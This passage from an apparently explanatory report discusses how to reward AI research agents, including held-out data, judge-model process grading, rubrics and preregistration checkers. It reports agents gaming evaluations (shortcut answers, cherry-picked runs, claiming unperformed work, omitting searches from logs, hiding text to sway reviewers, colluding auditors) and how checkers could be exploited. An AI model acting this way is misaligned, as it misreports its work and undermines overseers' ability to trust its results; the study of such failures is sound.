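Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm relies on the fact that a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. It computes each submission's error rate on the hidden labels. If that rate is lower than the best published error by more than a step η, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the best published error, and the entrant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

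With n hidden labels, k submissions and a suitable step, the Ladder's published error is very likely to be within an amount proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the lowest true error among the submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack creates a gap between published and true error proportional to √(k/n). With 4,000 labels, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies that gap by ten, but the Ladder's bound by only about 1.1.

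A version of the Ladder without settings to tune requires a submission to beat the record by more than the standard error of the difference. Blum and Hardt found that this version kept the bias small under a modified attack. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on the competition website Kaggle, where it produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's leaderboard. They suggest that scientists could use the Ladder to track progress on important public datasets.

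The protection weakens if one entrant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Anyone can run a hundred copies of an agent, so all the copies should share one best score to beat.

A drawback of using the Ladder as a training reward is that it gives most attempts the same score. If none of eight attempts clearly beats the best score so far, training has no differences to learn from. Both algorithms protect the holdout by withholding information that training would use, so they seem better suited to choosing among finished agents or outputs.

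### An agent loop at the Philadelphia Fed

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, shows what a holdout can reveal about an agent's search. Shin had Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, combine 23 forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area into one forecast. The agent could edit only one script. A fixed program ran each version on past data and computed its typical error over 65 quarters, from late 2000 to 2016. The agent kept a change if the error fell and otherwise went back to the previous version. A log recorded every attempt.

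Three separate runs totaled 661 attempts. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the runs ended, then scored the final scripts on it. The table gives each method's error relative to that of the simple average of all the forecasts, so values below 1 are better.

| Method | Search period | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of up to six forecasters, from an earlier study | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
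| Agent, run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Agent, run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Agent, run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

On the search data, all three runs looked like clear successes, and run 3 looked better than run 1. On the holdout, every run lost part of its advantage, and run 3 did worse than the simple average. The search scores alone gave no reason to suspect run 3.

The holdout has only 36 quarters, though, and none of the improvements is significant at 0.05. When Shin rebuilt the dataset from newly downloaded sources, run 3's result on the full holdout changed from 1.089 to 0.962, even though the new figures for past growth differed from the old ones by only 0.08 percentage points on average. If the agent earned a point for beating the simple average, run 3 would have earned it on only one version of the data. Run 2 was the strongest in both versions.

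The agents also drifted from their instructions, which asked them to tune one particular forecasting method and not to combine it with others. Run 2 ranked forecasters by their recent accuracy and then corrected for the latest error. That correction accounted for most of the run's advantage on the holdout. The log showed this kind of drift, which a holdout score can't detect because it measures only how well the final script predicts.

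The loop is a way of selecting scripts, and Shin did not train the model on the scores.

### Passing without being right

The most direct exploit is to obtain the locked data. An agent with internet access could download the later growth figures, so Shin recommends cutting off that access or keeping the holdout out of the agent's workspace. The split itself can also leak information if two members of one household land in different halves, or if someone picks the variables using the full dataset before dividing it. A chance pattern in one half can then partly reappear in the other. Splitting by household or site before any other processing prevents this. In Liu's simulated market, later months offered no protection because they repeated sequences from earlier ones.

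The model may also have learned the answer in training. Claude Opus 4.6's training text could have covered the economy of 2017 to 2025, so, as Shin notes, the model could have memorized holdout data that were kept out of its workspace. Disguising the names in well-known public datasets helps, as it did in Zhang and Li's tests, but data collected after the model's training are safer.

An agent can also make claims that are bound to replicate, for example that people who had a job last year earn more this year. The remedies for trivial claims under proper scoring rules work here too, and the scorer can require a minimum effect size to exclude effects that are statistically significant but tiny.

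Confounding is harder to deal with because an agent can benefit from it without any trick. Suppose people choose whether to join the job-training programme, and those who join would have earned $40 a month more anyway. With a standard error of $10 in each half, the claim that the programme raises earnings passes the locked test 98% of the time, even if the programme does nothing. A larger holdout would make the false claim even more likely to pass. Tomašev and colleagues point out more generally that retrospective data can establish correlations but not causes without further assumptions. A random split can therefore confirm the prediction that participants will earn more, but the scorer shouldn't reward the causal claim without a randomised study or a separate check of the research design.

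### Replication bounties

A scorer could pay others to run replications instead of running them all itself. Tomašev and colleagues propose a market in which a research agent would begin to earn licensing income from a finding after announcing it. A smart contract, a program that moves money when set conditions are met, would hold part of that income in escrow. The market would then offer an independent laboratory a bounty to repeat the experiment. The agent would receive the escrowed income only if the replication succeeded. If the replication failed, the market would notify everyone whose work built on the finding.

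Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the agent making a claim and the agent auditing it could defeat this by agreeing to report a false success and share the escrow. The paper's safeguards include assigning auditors by a cryptographic lottery, hiding the claimant's identity, and having each auditor commit to a verdict before any verdicts become public. Agents caught cheating would lose their reputation, their permissions and a deposit.

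The paper concludes that these measures would make collusion highly unlikely, but it gives no test or calculation. The likelihood depends heavily on how often cheats get caught. If two agents split a $100 escrow evenly and face a 10% chance of detection, each expects to gain $45, so only a deposit above $450 would deter them. Few small laboratories could afford to lock up many deposits of that size. Blind assignment also does little if one owner runs both agents, and Tomašev and colleagues call for strict identity checks because a single party can create many agents under different names.

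The bounty's terms can also create bias. An auditor paid only for successful replications has a reason to find success, and one paid only for refutations can make an effect disappear by measuring carelessly. A fixed fee for a sound study, whatever its result, avoids both biases.

The scheme is still a proposal, and it also needs a way to prove that an experiment took place, since a laboratory could invent its measurements and collect the bounty. The paper suggests using instruments that cryptographically sign their readings, but notes that someone could still deceive the sensor or substitute a different sample.

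### Cost, delay and noise

Testing a claim on the locked half of a dataset costs almost nothing, whereas a new study can cost more than training the agent. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market, and point out that testing drought-resistant crops takes at least one growing season. Fisher-R1's training used thousands of tasks with eight attempts at each, far more than anyone could check with new trials. By the time a slow replication is finished, developers may also have replaced the agent that made the claim. New studies are therefore more useful for auditing a sample of an agent's claims, to see whether the reward based on locked data still favors true ones.

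A single replication is also a noisy reward. Suppose one attempt makes a true claim and another makes a false one, and each claim gets its own replication with 80% power. The true claim scores higher 76% of the time, the two tie 23% of the time, and the false claim scores higher 1% of the time. Training can tolerate this noise over many examples.

But the power is often lower than planned, because a search tends to pick estimates that are too large. If the scorer sizes a replication to have 80% power for the reported effect, and the real effect is half as large, the actual power is 29%. The true claim then scores higher than a false one only 27% of the time, and the two tie 69% of the time. The agent would learn little from most such pairs, and if failed replications are penalized, training would discourage true claims about modest effects. The scorer can avoid this by sizing the replication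 for the smallest effect that would matter, which requires a larger study.

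## Grading how the analysis was done

A replication test can confirm a claim that rests on an unfair comparison, even though anyone who read the code would notice the problem. Process grading bases the reward on a review of the analysis by a human or a judge model (a language model that grades another model's work). The reviewer scores how the agent designed the analysis, which assumptions it checked, what it disclosed, and whether its claim fits its evidence. Ideally the score doesn't depend on whether the agent found an effect, so a careful null result can earn full marks.

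### Correct answers from invalid methods

The main evidence for grading the process comes from science problems with known answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that reach the correct answer by guessing, searching or recalling it at the step the problem was meant to test. Their judge model found such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level, and 37.4% on HLE, a very hard benchmark. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of credited answers were reached through a shortcut.

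The judge was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, so it couldn't mark work as bad just because the answer was wrong. A reward built on it could be C × (1 − H), where C is 1 for a correct answer and H is 1 if the judge finds a shortcut. But the judge caught only 61% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed. An agent that can't derive an answer but can guess it correctly would still expect about 0.39 points for guessing, against 0 for abstaining. To remove that incentive, the reward for a caught shortcut would have to be −0.64 or lower.

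Process graders can also penalise good work. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the product's sixth root, tested nearby numbers, and found six primes whose product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched for the primes instead of deriving them with number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is right.

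An instruction not to use shortcuts had a similar drawback. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of correct answers reached without a shortcut fell from 41.2% to 35.2%, so nearly half of the drop in accuracy came from losing answers that the judge considered valid.

### From rubric items to a reward

A rubric is a list of things to grade, with a description of what earns each score. A rubric for the job-training trial might look like this:

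| Item | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Compares people who attended with people who didn't | Drops admitted people who never attended, and says so | Compares everyone the lottery admitted with everyone it turned away |
| Assumption checks | Ignores people missing from the follow-up | Counts them | Tests whether their absence could change the conclusion |
| Disclosure | Reports one outcome of 20 and omits the rest | Mentions other outcomes without results | Lists all 20 with results |
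| Fit of claim to evidence | Claims an effect that the interval doesn't support | Gives the interval but overstates it in the summary | Claims only what the interval supports |

The simplest reward is the average of the item scores. If an agent gets the first two items right, then searches 20 outcomes and reports the best as a discovery, it scores 0.5. An agent that instead lists all 20 and concludes that nothing stands out scores 1. An idle agent scores 0 because it has no design to grade, which avoids the main problem with a flat reward for null results.

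### The Replica tasks

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used a rubric to train a research agent called Faraday. They built a set of 310 tasks, called Replica, from 100 well-known papers. For each task, a language model located a results figure and software removed it from the paper. The agent gets the rest of the paper and the figure's caption, and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate the figure by running the experiment. If the original experiment is too large, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

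Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, to keep the rubric focused on the paper's claim instead of details such as axis ranges. The agent never saw the rubric, which covers how closely the new figure resembles the original, whether the new figure supports the paper's claim, whether the code implements the paper's method, how well the agent used its time, and whether it acted with integrity.

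One task concerns a 2002 paper on LSTMs, a type of neural network with memory cells. The paper claims that extra "peephole" connections help the network learn precise timing from fewer training examples. An agent scores 0 on the implementation item if it trains only one kind of network, 0.5 if it builds both but leaves out part of the peephole design, and 1 if it builds both correctly and compares them at several time intervals. It loses no points for using fewer repetitions than the original paper.

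The judge was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had ten minutes to inspect the agent's code, its saved versions, the finished figure and the full log, and it could rerun the code. It scored each of the five dimensions from 0 to 1, and the reward was the average of the five scores.

Language-model judges give different scores when they grade the same work twice. In the last quarter of training, Falck and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging three readings of the same work. Three readings with the task-specific rubrics were as reliable as eight with a single general prompt. The judge also marked which steps of a session deserved the most credit, and training weighted those steps more heavily. When the researchers removed these weights late in training, rewards collapsed within about 50 updates.

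To look for bias, which averaging can't remove, the researchers asked experts to rank six attempts at each of ten tasks. The judge put about 60% of pairs in the same order as a human did, where chance would give 50%. Two humans agreed on about 65% of pairs. Two readings of the judge agreed on 83%, so its rankings matched each other far more often than they matched a human's. The researchers chose tasks on which the rubric judge and a simpler judge disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher.

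### What training changed

Faraday is a trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. It plans the experiments and delegates the programming to Codex. On the test tasks, the judge scored it 6% higher on average than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5 working alone, and it beat both on 60% of tasks. Both comparison models date from earlier in 2026, and newer models now outperform them.

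These scores come from the same judge used to train Faraday. Human experts provide some independent support, ranking Faraday's attempt above both rivals' in 29 of 41 comparisons, when chance would give about 14. But the researchers used only attempts that the judge had already rated much higher than the rivals', so the result doesn't show whether experts would prefer Faraday's attempts on average.

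On the training tasks, Faraday's lead came from more thorough experiments, closer support for the paper's claim and closer resemblance to the original figure. On faithful implementation and integrity, it only matched Claude, which wasn't trained on Replica. So the scores don't show that process grading made Faraday more honest than a leading model without that training.

Individual sessions are more encouraging. In one LSTM task, the networks failed to learn at first, and Codex tried to build in the desired behaviour by hand. Faraday stopped Codex and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered its network toward the expected behaviour, then picked a saved version that showed that behaviour. A grader who saw only the figures could have preferred either result.

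Falck and colleagues report no reward hacking by Faraday. They suggest that a judge who reviews a whole session afterwards is harder to exploit than a fixed test. However, the sessions they compared by hand were mainly those where Faraday led by the widest margin. To find reward hacking, they would need to search for attempts that the judge scored highly and experts scored poorly.

### A grade that is not blind to the result

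Replica's judge sees the original figure, and two of the five scores depend on matching the paper, so an agent that runs a sound experiment and gets a different result risks losing points. For the peephole claim, the rubric gives full marks for a contrary result if the agent attributes it to the smaller experiment and says so clearly. The rubric doesn't cover the case where a sound replication shows that the paper was wrong. An agent trained on many such rubrics could learn to blame its own experiment whenever its results contradict published ones.

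Falck and colleagues limited this problem by choosing highly cited papers, whose results probably hold. They acknowledge that a larger set of tasks would include findings that don't replicate, which judges would have to recognise. Some of the original figures were probably in the models' training data, so an agent may be able to aim for the original result.

A further test shows how this can go wrong. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 invent 20 variants of the tasks, and in ten of them it changed the paper's claim, usually to the opposite. In one variant, a correction step in a popular training algorithm makes no difference, although the real paper found that it does. Claude rewrote the paper's text and figure to match. The judge preferred Faraday's work to GPT-5.5's on 19 of the 20 variants, which the researchers treat as a weak sign of innovation. But nobody had run experiments to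 establish the invented results. If the real paper was right, an honest agent would have to contradict the figure that the judge was using. The researchers note that they never validated the judge on these tasks.

A developer could reduce the bias by having one judge grade the method with all results hidden and a second judge check only whether the conclusion follows from the results. A simple test is to reverse the sign of the result throughout a finished session and grade it again. If the method score changes, the judge is rewarding the result.

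### Reading the paper, the log or the code

A judge that reads only the finished paper misses most of the problems a process grade is meant to catch. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither agent could have seen it before.

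Both agents ran several experiments and used an internal score, which included results on the test data, to choose which to write up. They favoured experiments with strong test results, even when the training or validation results were weak. They also sometimes created their own datasets, or used only part of the one provided, without saying so. The paper may show no sign of either practice.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model decide whether the agents' work contained such problems. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, and 74% of the time when also given the log and code.

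In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Undisclosed tests are also omissions, so a grader who reads only the paper may miss them too. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by objecting to everything.

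Grading the paper against the log and code uncovers many more flaws. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 problems by asking ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists also stated what a follow-up paper on each problem would have to achieve. Nine agents attempted every problem, and GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 submissions four times for integrity, completeness and whether it met the scientist's standard. *Beyond fabrication* explains that the judge had to answer pass, fail or undetermined for every item, with a written reason and pointers to the evidence.

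None of the submissions passed all three parts, and 114 failed on integrity. The most common reasons were that the paper claimed work the agent hadn't done, that the paper, code and protocol didn't match, and that numbers contradicted the recorded results. Missing a single integrity item fails a submission, so a paper could fail without being fabricated. On a rubric with 20 independent items, an agent that satisfied each one 95% of the time would pass them all only 36% of the time.

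Of the 21 submissions that passed the integrity assessment, GPT-6 Astra wrote 11, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. It may be the most careful agent, or it may have graded its own submissions leniently, and these totals can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Strict pass-or-fail grading would make a poor training reward here, because every attempt would earn zero. Lee and colleagues also compute the share of items passed, which would distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Grading took about 28 minutes per submission, compared with more than 14 hours for the research, so the judge would add little to training time.

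A report can be wrong even when its files are complete and agree with it. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested a program that traces every number in a report to its source. The program caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their own results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all contained the same wrong result. A model auditor flagged 23 of those 25, 21 of them for a real fault. Dong established the true results by rerunning the code.

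### How much judges miss

Dong also measured how often a model auditor flags faulty programs and how often it flags correct ones. The general programs in the table are short Python functions, and the faulty ones had already passed visible tests, so their faults were hard to find. Each scientific program carries out one step of a larger research problem.

| Programs and auditor | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
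|---|---|---|
| General, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| General, 20 readings by three groups of models | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Scientific, eight readings, told the whole problem was the task | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific, eight readings, told one step was the task | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Scientific, one reading, told one step was the task | 61.7% | 19.8% |

Extra readings find more faults but also produce more false alarms. Describing the scientific task differently nearly halved the false alarms on the same programs. For general code, adding one sentence telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests didn't cover raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56.

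If a fifth of an agent's programs were faulty and a single reading performed as in the bottom row, only 44% of the programs it flagged would be faulty. Penalizing every flagged program would therefore penalize more sound programs than faulty ones. Some apparent false alarms may be correct, though. Dong read a sample of them and found that some pointed to real mismatches between the program and its instructions.

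Human reviewers also make mistakes, so their judgments can't be treated as ground truth. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors. It also describes a study in which an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found mistakes by both.

### Ways to look careful

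Training against a judge can teach an agent to look careful instead of being careful. The easiest way to do this is to run checks that can't fail. An agent studying earnings could repeat its analysis after dropping a random 1% of participants, or after adding a control variable unrelated to earnings, then report that the result "survived two robustness checks". A rubric that counts checks would reward this. The scorer should credit a check only if it could have changed the conclusion. It can test this by planting a flaw in a copy of the data and seeing whether the check detects it.

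An agent can also tailor its write-up to the judge's preferences. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times, using the judge's comments on earlier attempts. Much of the final version is good scientific advice, such as running at least three repetitions and reporting an honest failure. But it also describes some corrections as a way to recover "cheap points", and tells the agent to use almost all of its hour and to include two prescribed statements in the write-up. The new instructions barely raised the scores, but training could have a larger effect because it makes many more attempts and adjusts the model itself.

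Adding caveats is another easy way to appear careful. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents attempted the research questions of two papers, and the original researchers reviewed and rejected both attempts. One reviewer called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", to the point that it obscured what the agent had done. A judge that gives points for every stated limitation would encourage this style. Cruder methods include hiding text in a submission to influence an automated reviewer.

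The agent could also leave the search out of the log. It might try 20 outcomes in one session, then start a clean session that tests only the best one. The environment should therefore write the log and include every session that accessed the data. In Replica, the software records sessions automatically and the instructions forbid the agent to alter the records. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes a similar rule for journals, which would use the code and its outputs to generate a summary for reviewers that authors can't edit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that 83% of 24 research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

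### Hidden rubrics, reruns and human audits

Hiding the rubric stops an agent from reading the answers directly, but the agent can still learn them gradually from its scores during training. Faraday's training produced roughly 50,000 graded attempts, and each task came up about 27 times. Developers can change the rubric's wording and the judge between rounds, and keep some rubrics and judges only for testing. A hidden rubric may also penalise an agent for missing something it had no reason to do. Lee and colleagues instead told the agents every condition in advance, and almost all the submissions still failed on integrity. Disclosing an item is safer when it requires work, such as making every number traceable to the log, than when the agent can satisfy it by writing a sentence.

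How the scorer combines the items also affects how often it must catch cheating to deter it. Suppose an honest agent scores 1 on four of Replica's five dimensions and 0.5 on supporting the paper's claim, for an average of 0.9. It could raise that to 1 by picking a favourable run. If the judge notices and lowers only the integrity score to 0, the agent still gets 0.8, so cheating raises its expected reward if the chance of detection is below 50%. If an integrity failure cancels the whole reward, that threshold falls to 10%. But cancelling the reward also makes false alarms more harmful, since at the 19.8% rate in Dong's last row, about one honest attempt in five would receive no reward.

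Spot reruns make the stricter rule more practical. If a rerun always exposes an invented number, rerunning one submission in eight is enough to remove the incentive to invent one in this example, with little risk of penalizing an honest agent. The scorer must choose which submissions to rerun after the agent has finished, and run the code on a clean machine. A rerun won't expose a biased comparison or an undisclosed search, because the code will produce the same number. To catch those, the judge still needs the log, or an analysis plan to compare with the report.

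Human auditors are most useful for catching the problems that models tend to miss. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study of 72 student research projects in which agents reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. In *FARS* (2026), a system that generated 166 papers, human reviewers compare each manuscript with its code, logs and raw output to look for eight kinds of integrity failure.

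People can measure the judge's errors by grading a random sample of training attempts when there are thousands, too many to grade in full. Ren and colleagues did this by having experts in mathematics, physics and chemistry label 300 solutions. Their judge caught 76% of the confirmed shortcuts in mathematics but only 44% in chemistry, so an agent trained against it would have had the most to gain from shortcuts in chemistry.

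## Checking the analysis against a preregistered plan

A judge that reviews a finished analysis has to decide whether each choice was reasonable, and many p-hacked choices look reasonable. Testing the effect of job training on debt is reasonable, unless the agent chose debt because it found no effect on employment. Such choices are easier to check against an analysis plan, in which the agent states its hypothesis, outcome, sample and test before it sees any results. The scorer later checks whether the agent followed the plan. Researchers call this preregistration when they file the plan with a public registry.

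### From plan to reward

For the job-training trial with 20 outcomes, the procedure could go like this:

1. The scorer gives the agent the question, a description of every variable, and the data from before the programme began. It withholds all 20 outcomes.
2. The agent writes its plan, preferably with code that already runs on made-up data.
3. The environment timestamps the plan and stores a copy that the agent can't edit.
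4. The scorer releases the outcomes and runs the planned code. The agent may then explore the data further.
5. The agent writes its report and lists every departure from the plan, with reasons.
6. A checker compares the plan, the log and the report field by field.

Suppose the agent planned to use employment as its main outcome, found no effect, tested the other 19 outcomes and reported debt as the main outcome instead. If it doesn't disclose the change, this is called outcome switching.

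| Field | Plan | Log | Report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The programme improves participants' finances | (none) | As planned | Match |
| Main outcome | Employment after 12 months | All 20 outcomes | Debt after 12 months | Undisclosed deviation |
| Sample | Everyone in the lottery | Omits 60 people with no follow-up data | Omits the 60 and explains why | Disclosed deviation |
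| Test | Difference in averages, threshold 0.05 | As planned | As planned | Match |
| Number of tests | 1 | 20 | 1 | Undisclosed deviation |

The hypothesis is broad enough to cover both employment and debt, so a checker that compared only hypotheses would pass this report. Comparing the plan with the report reveals the switch from one outcome to the other, but the checker needs the log to see that the agent ran 20 tests. The checker also has to judge whether leaving out the missing participants is harmless or could bias the result because the programme affected who answered the follow-up survey.

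The scorer could cancel the whole reward if the agent departs from the planned outcome, sample or test without disclosing it. If the reward is one point for a statistically significant result, a perfect checker cuts the agent's chance of earning it on a useless programme from 64% to 5%. But an honest null result still earns nothing, so the check works better alongside a reward that credits null results. No published study appears to have trained a research agent with such a check.

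### What happened with human plans

Decades of public registries for clinical trials show that filing a plan achieves little if nobody compares it with the paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) monitored trials as they appeared in five leading medical journals and wrote to the journals about each misreported one. They found problems in 58 of 67 trials. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the 67 papers left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing it, an average of more than five of each per trial. These counts include secondary outcomes, so they don't show how often researchers switched the main one.

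Registered Reports enforce the plan more strictly. Before the results exist, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 44% of Registered Reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of standard papers. Part of this gap may arise because researchers choose the format for claims they already doubt. The format also changes the incentive, because researchers get published whatever they find. The gap therefore can't show how much a locked plan would do for an agent that is still rewarded more for positive results.

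### How well automated checkers work

Comparing a paper with its preregistered plan is slow, so few reviewers do it. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of medical reviewers had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. The tool it presents, also called RegCheck, does most of the reading for the reviewer. It splits the plan and the paper into short passages. For each field the user wants to compare, it retrieves the passages closest in meaning, along with some that match keywords. A language model then gives a verdict of deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence, and cites the passages behind it. By default the model judges each field in a separate call, so that a mistake about the hypothesis doesn't affect its verdict on the outcome.

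Cummins and colleagues illustrate RegCheck with an invented diabetes trial. The researchers registered the average change in blood sugar as the main outcome, but the paper reports the share of patients who got below a set level, which RegCheck marks as a deviation. It also flags a change in the kidney-function threshold for excluding patients, from 30 to 45, which a reader could easily miss. It marks the sample size as a deviation because the trial stopped early, with 212 of a planned 300 patients. The paper reported this shortfall openly, and it may have been unavoidable, so a reward that deducted points for every flag would penalise it unfairly.

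RegCheck returns "insufficient evidence" when it can't find a registered secondary outcome in the paper, because the result may be in a supplement that the user didn't upload. That is sensible for a human reviewer, but in training it would let an agent avoid a "deviation" verdict by leaving out a disappointing outcome. A scorer that has the complete report should treat a missing planned outcome as an undisclosed deviation.

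RegCheck has no published accuracy figures yet. Cummins and colleagues say it seems very accurate in their own testing and has caught deviations they had missed, but they warn users to verify its results. They plan to measure whether it agrees with human raters as often as the raters agree with each other, and to test it on artificial papers with planted inconsistencies.

Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) give error rates for one part of the task in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*. They asked small open-weight models whether a trial's planned main outcome matched the outcome in its results, and compared the answers with a human annotator's labels on 2,496 pairs. Some pairs require medical knowledge. For example, "glycaemic control" matches a planned measure of HbA1c, a blood-sugar marker, but "systolic blood pressure" doesn't match a plan to study blood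 pressure in general, because it covers only part of the planned outcome.

The researchers report F1, which combines precision and recall in finding the matching outcomes. The best single model reached 0.75, and a majority vote of three models reached 0.78. The vote's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flags about 21% of matching outcomes as switched and misses about 7% of mismatches.

Those error rates are tolerable if a reviewer rereads every flagged paper, but they cause problems in a reward. If one report in ten switches its outcome, two-thirds of the flagged reports are honest. Suppose the scorer awards a point for a significant result and withholds it from flagged reports. On the useless programme, an honest agent earns the point 4% of the time. An agent that switches to the best-looking of the other 19 outcomes whenever its planned one isn't significant earns it 8% of the time,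 even though the checker catches 93% of switches. Deducting a tenth of a point for every flagged report would remove that advantage, but false flags would take away about half of what the honest agent earns.

During training, an agent would also learn to exploit the checker's particular weaknesses. Ajdovec and colleagues found that one model tended to accept outcomes that had been only partly reported. An agent could learn to plan compound outcomes, such as pain and knee movement, and report only the half that gave a positive result. When the researchers told the models to reject partial matches, most models' F1 scores improved or fell only slightly, but Llama-3-8B then recognised only a third of the real matches.

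These models have seven or eight billion parameters and are about two years old, so a current leading model would probably do better. Older language models trained specifically for the task scored 0.87 to 0.90, although on an easier dataset that contained duplicates. A research agent's outcomes are columns in a dataset, so the scorer can require the agent to name the column in its plan, then use ordinary software to check which column the code analysed. A language model is needed only to judge whether the report describes that column correctly and whether the reasons given for any departures from the plan are sound.

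### When a plan is worth having

*Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) uses economic theory to work out when a distrustful decision-maker should require a plan. In the model, an analyst who wants the decision-maker to accept that an effect exists can hide results but can't falsify them. The decision-maker doesn't know which results the analyst has, so the analyst can always claim that a missing experiment never took place.

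In their example, two sites may each produce an estimate of the same effect. The first site's estimate is available 90% of the time and the second's 50%. The table compares four rules, using a one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold. The last column assumes a true effect twice each estimate's standard error.

| Decision-maker's rule | Accepts an effect when there is none | Accepts a real effect |
|---|---|---|
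| Test whatever the analyst reports | 7.5% | 73% |
| Accept only if both sites are reported | 2.3% | 40% |
| Use only the first site | 4.5% | 57% |
| Have the analyst name its available sites in advance, then report them all | 4.8% | 72% |

The plan keeps false alarms below 5% with almost no loss in the ability to detect a real effect. The differences grow with more sites. When Kasy and Spiess extend the example to ten sites, testing whatever the analyst reports produces false alarms nearly half the time. Accepting an effect only when all ten sites are reported detects a real effect less than 5% of the time.

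They prove that a decision rule works with a self-interested analyst only if it meets two conditions. Reporting more results must never leave the analyst worse off, and the analyst must do best by stating its private information truthfully before seeing the data. They note that the second condition defines a proper scoring rule. For hypothesis tests, the best rule lets the analyst choose any valid test in advance, then runs that test with worst-case assumptions about whatever the analyst leaves out. A scorer can apply this by treating a planned test missing from the report as failed.

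The model also implies that a plan adds little in some situations. If the analyst and the decision-maker want the same thing, the analyst has no reason to hide results. Rewarding a sound null result as much as a positive finding brings an agent's goals closer to the decision-maker's. A plan also adds little if the decision-maker knows which results exist, because it can demand all of them. A training environment that records every session comes close to this, so its log partly replaces the plan.

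A plan is still useful in such an environment because it lets the agent use its prior knowledge. An agent that expects job training to affect employment more than health can commit its one test to employment, and the scorer doesn't need the same knowledge. Plans matter more outside training, where people run agents on their own computers and could delete the sessions with null results.

### Agents that may already know the results

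Human researchers usually write a trial's plan before the data exist. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, note that when the data already exist, it is hard to verify that the plan came first. One solution they mention is to use restricted data, such as the US Census Bureau's, which researchers often can't access until the bureau approves a detailed proposal. An agent's environment can enforce the same order by keeping the outcomes in storage the agent can't reach until it has submitted its plan.

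This prevents simple peeking, but the agent may remember a well-known dataset from its training text. Using new or disguised data addresses this problem. The agent may also have explored the data in an earlier session and left itself notes, which can be addressed by a log that covers every session.

As with held-out data, reinforcement learning can undermine a locked plan even if the agent follows the plan in every session. Suppose eight attempts at the useless programme each plan to test a different outcome, and a significant result earns the reward. There is a 34% chance that at least one attempt finds a false effect, and training then makes that attempt's plan more likely. When the same dataset comes up again, the agent may plan to test the outcome that happened to give a significant result. Every timestamp is correct, even though the training procedure has already searched the data. A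 reward that doesn't depend on the sign or significance of the result prevents this.

Low cost also makes it easy to run many versions of an experiment and report only some of them. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, considers behavioural experiments that use language models as participants. She simulated one on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a person's estimate toward it. She ran 2,430 versions that varied the model, prompt, question and treatment of outliers, and the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could choose three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check.

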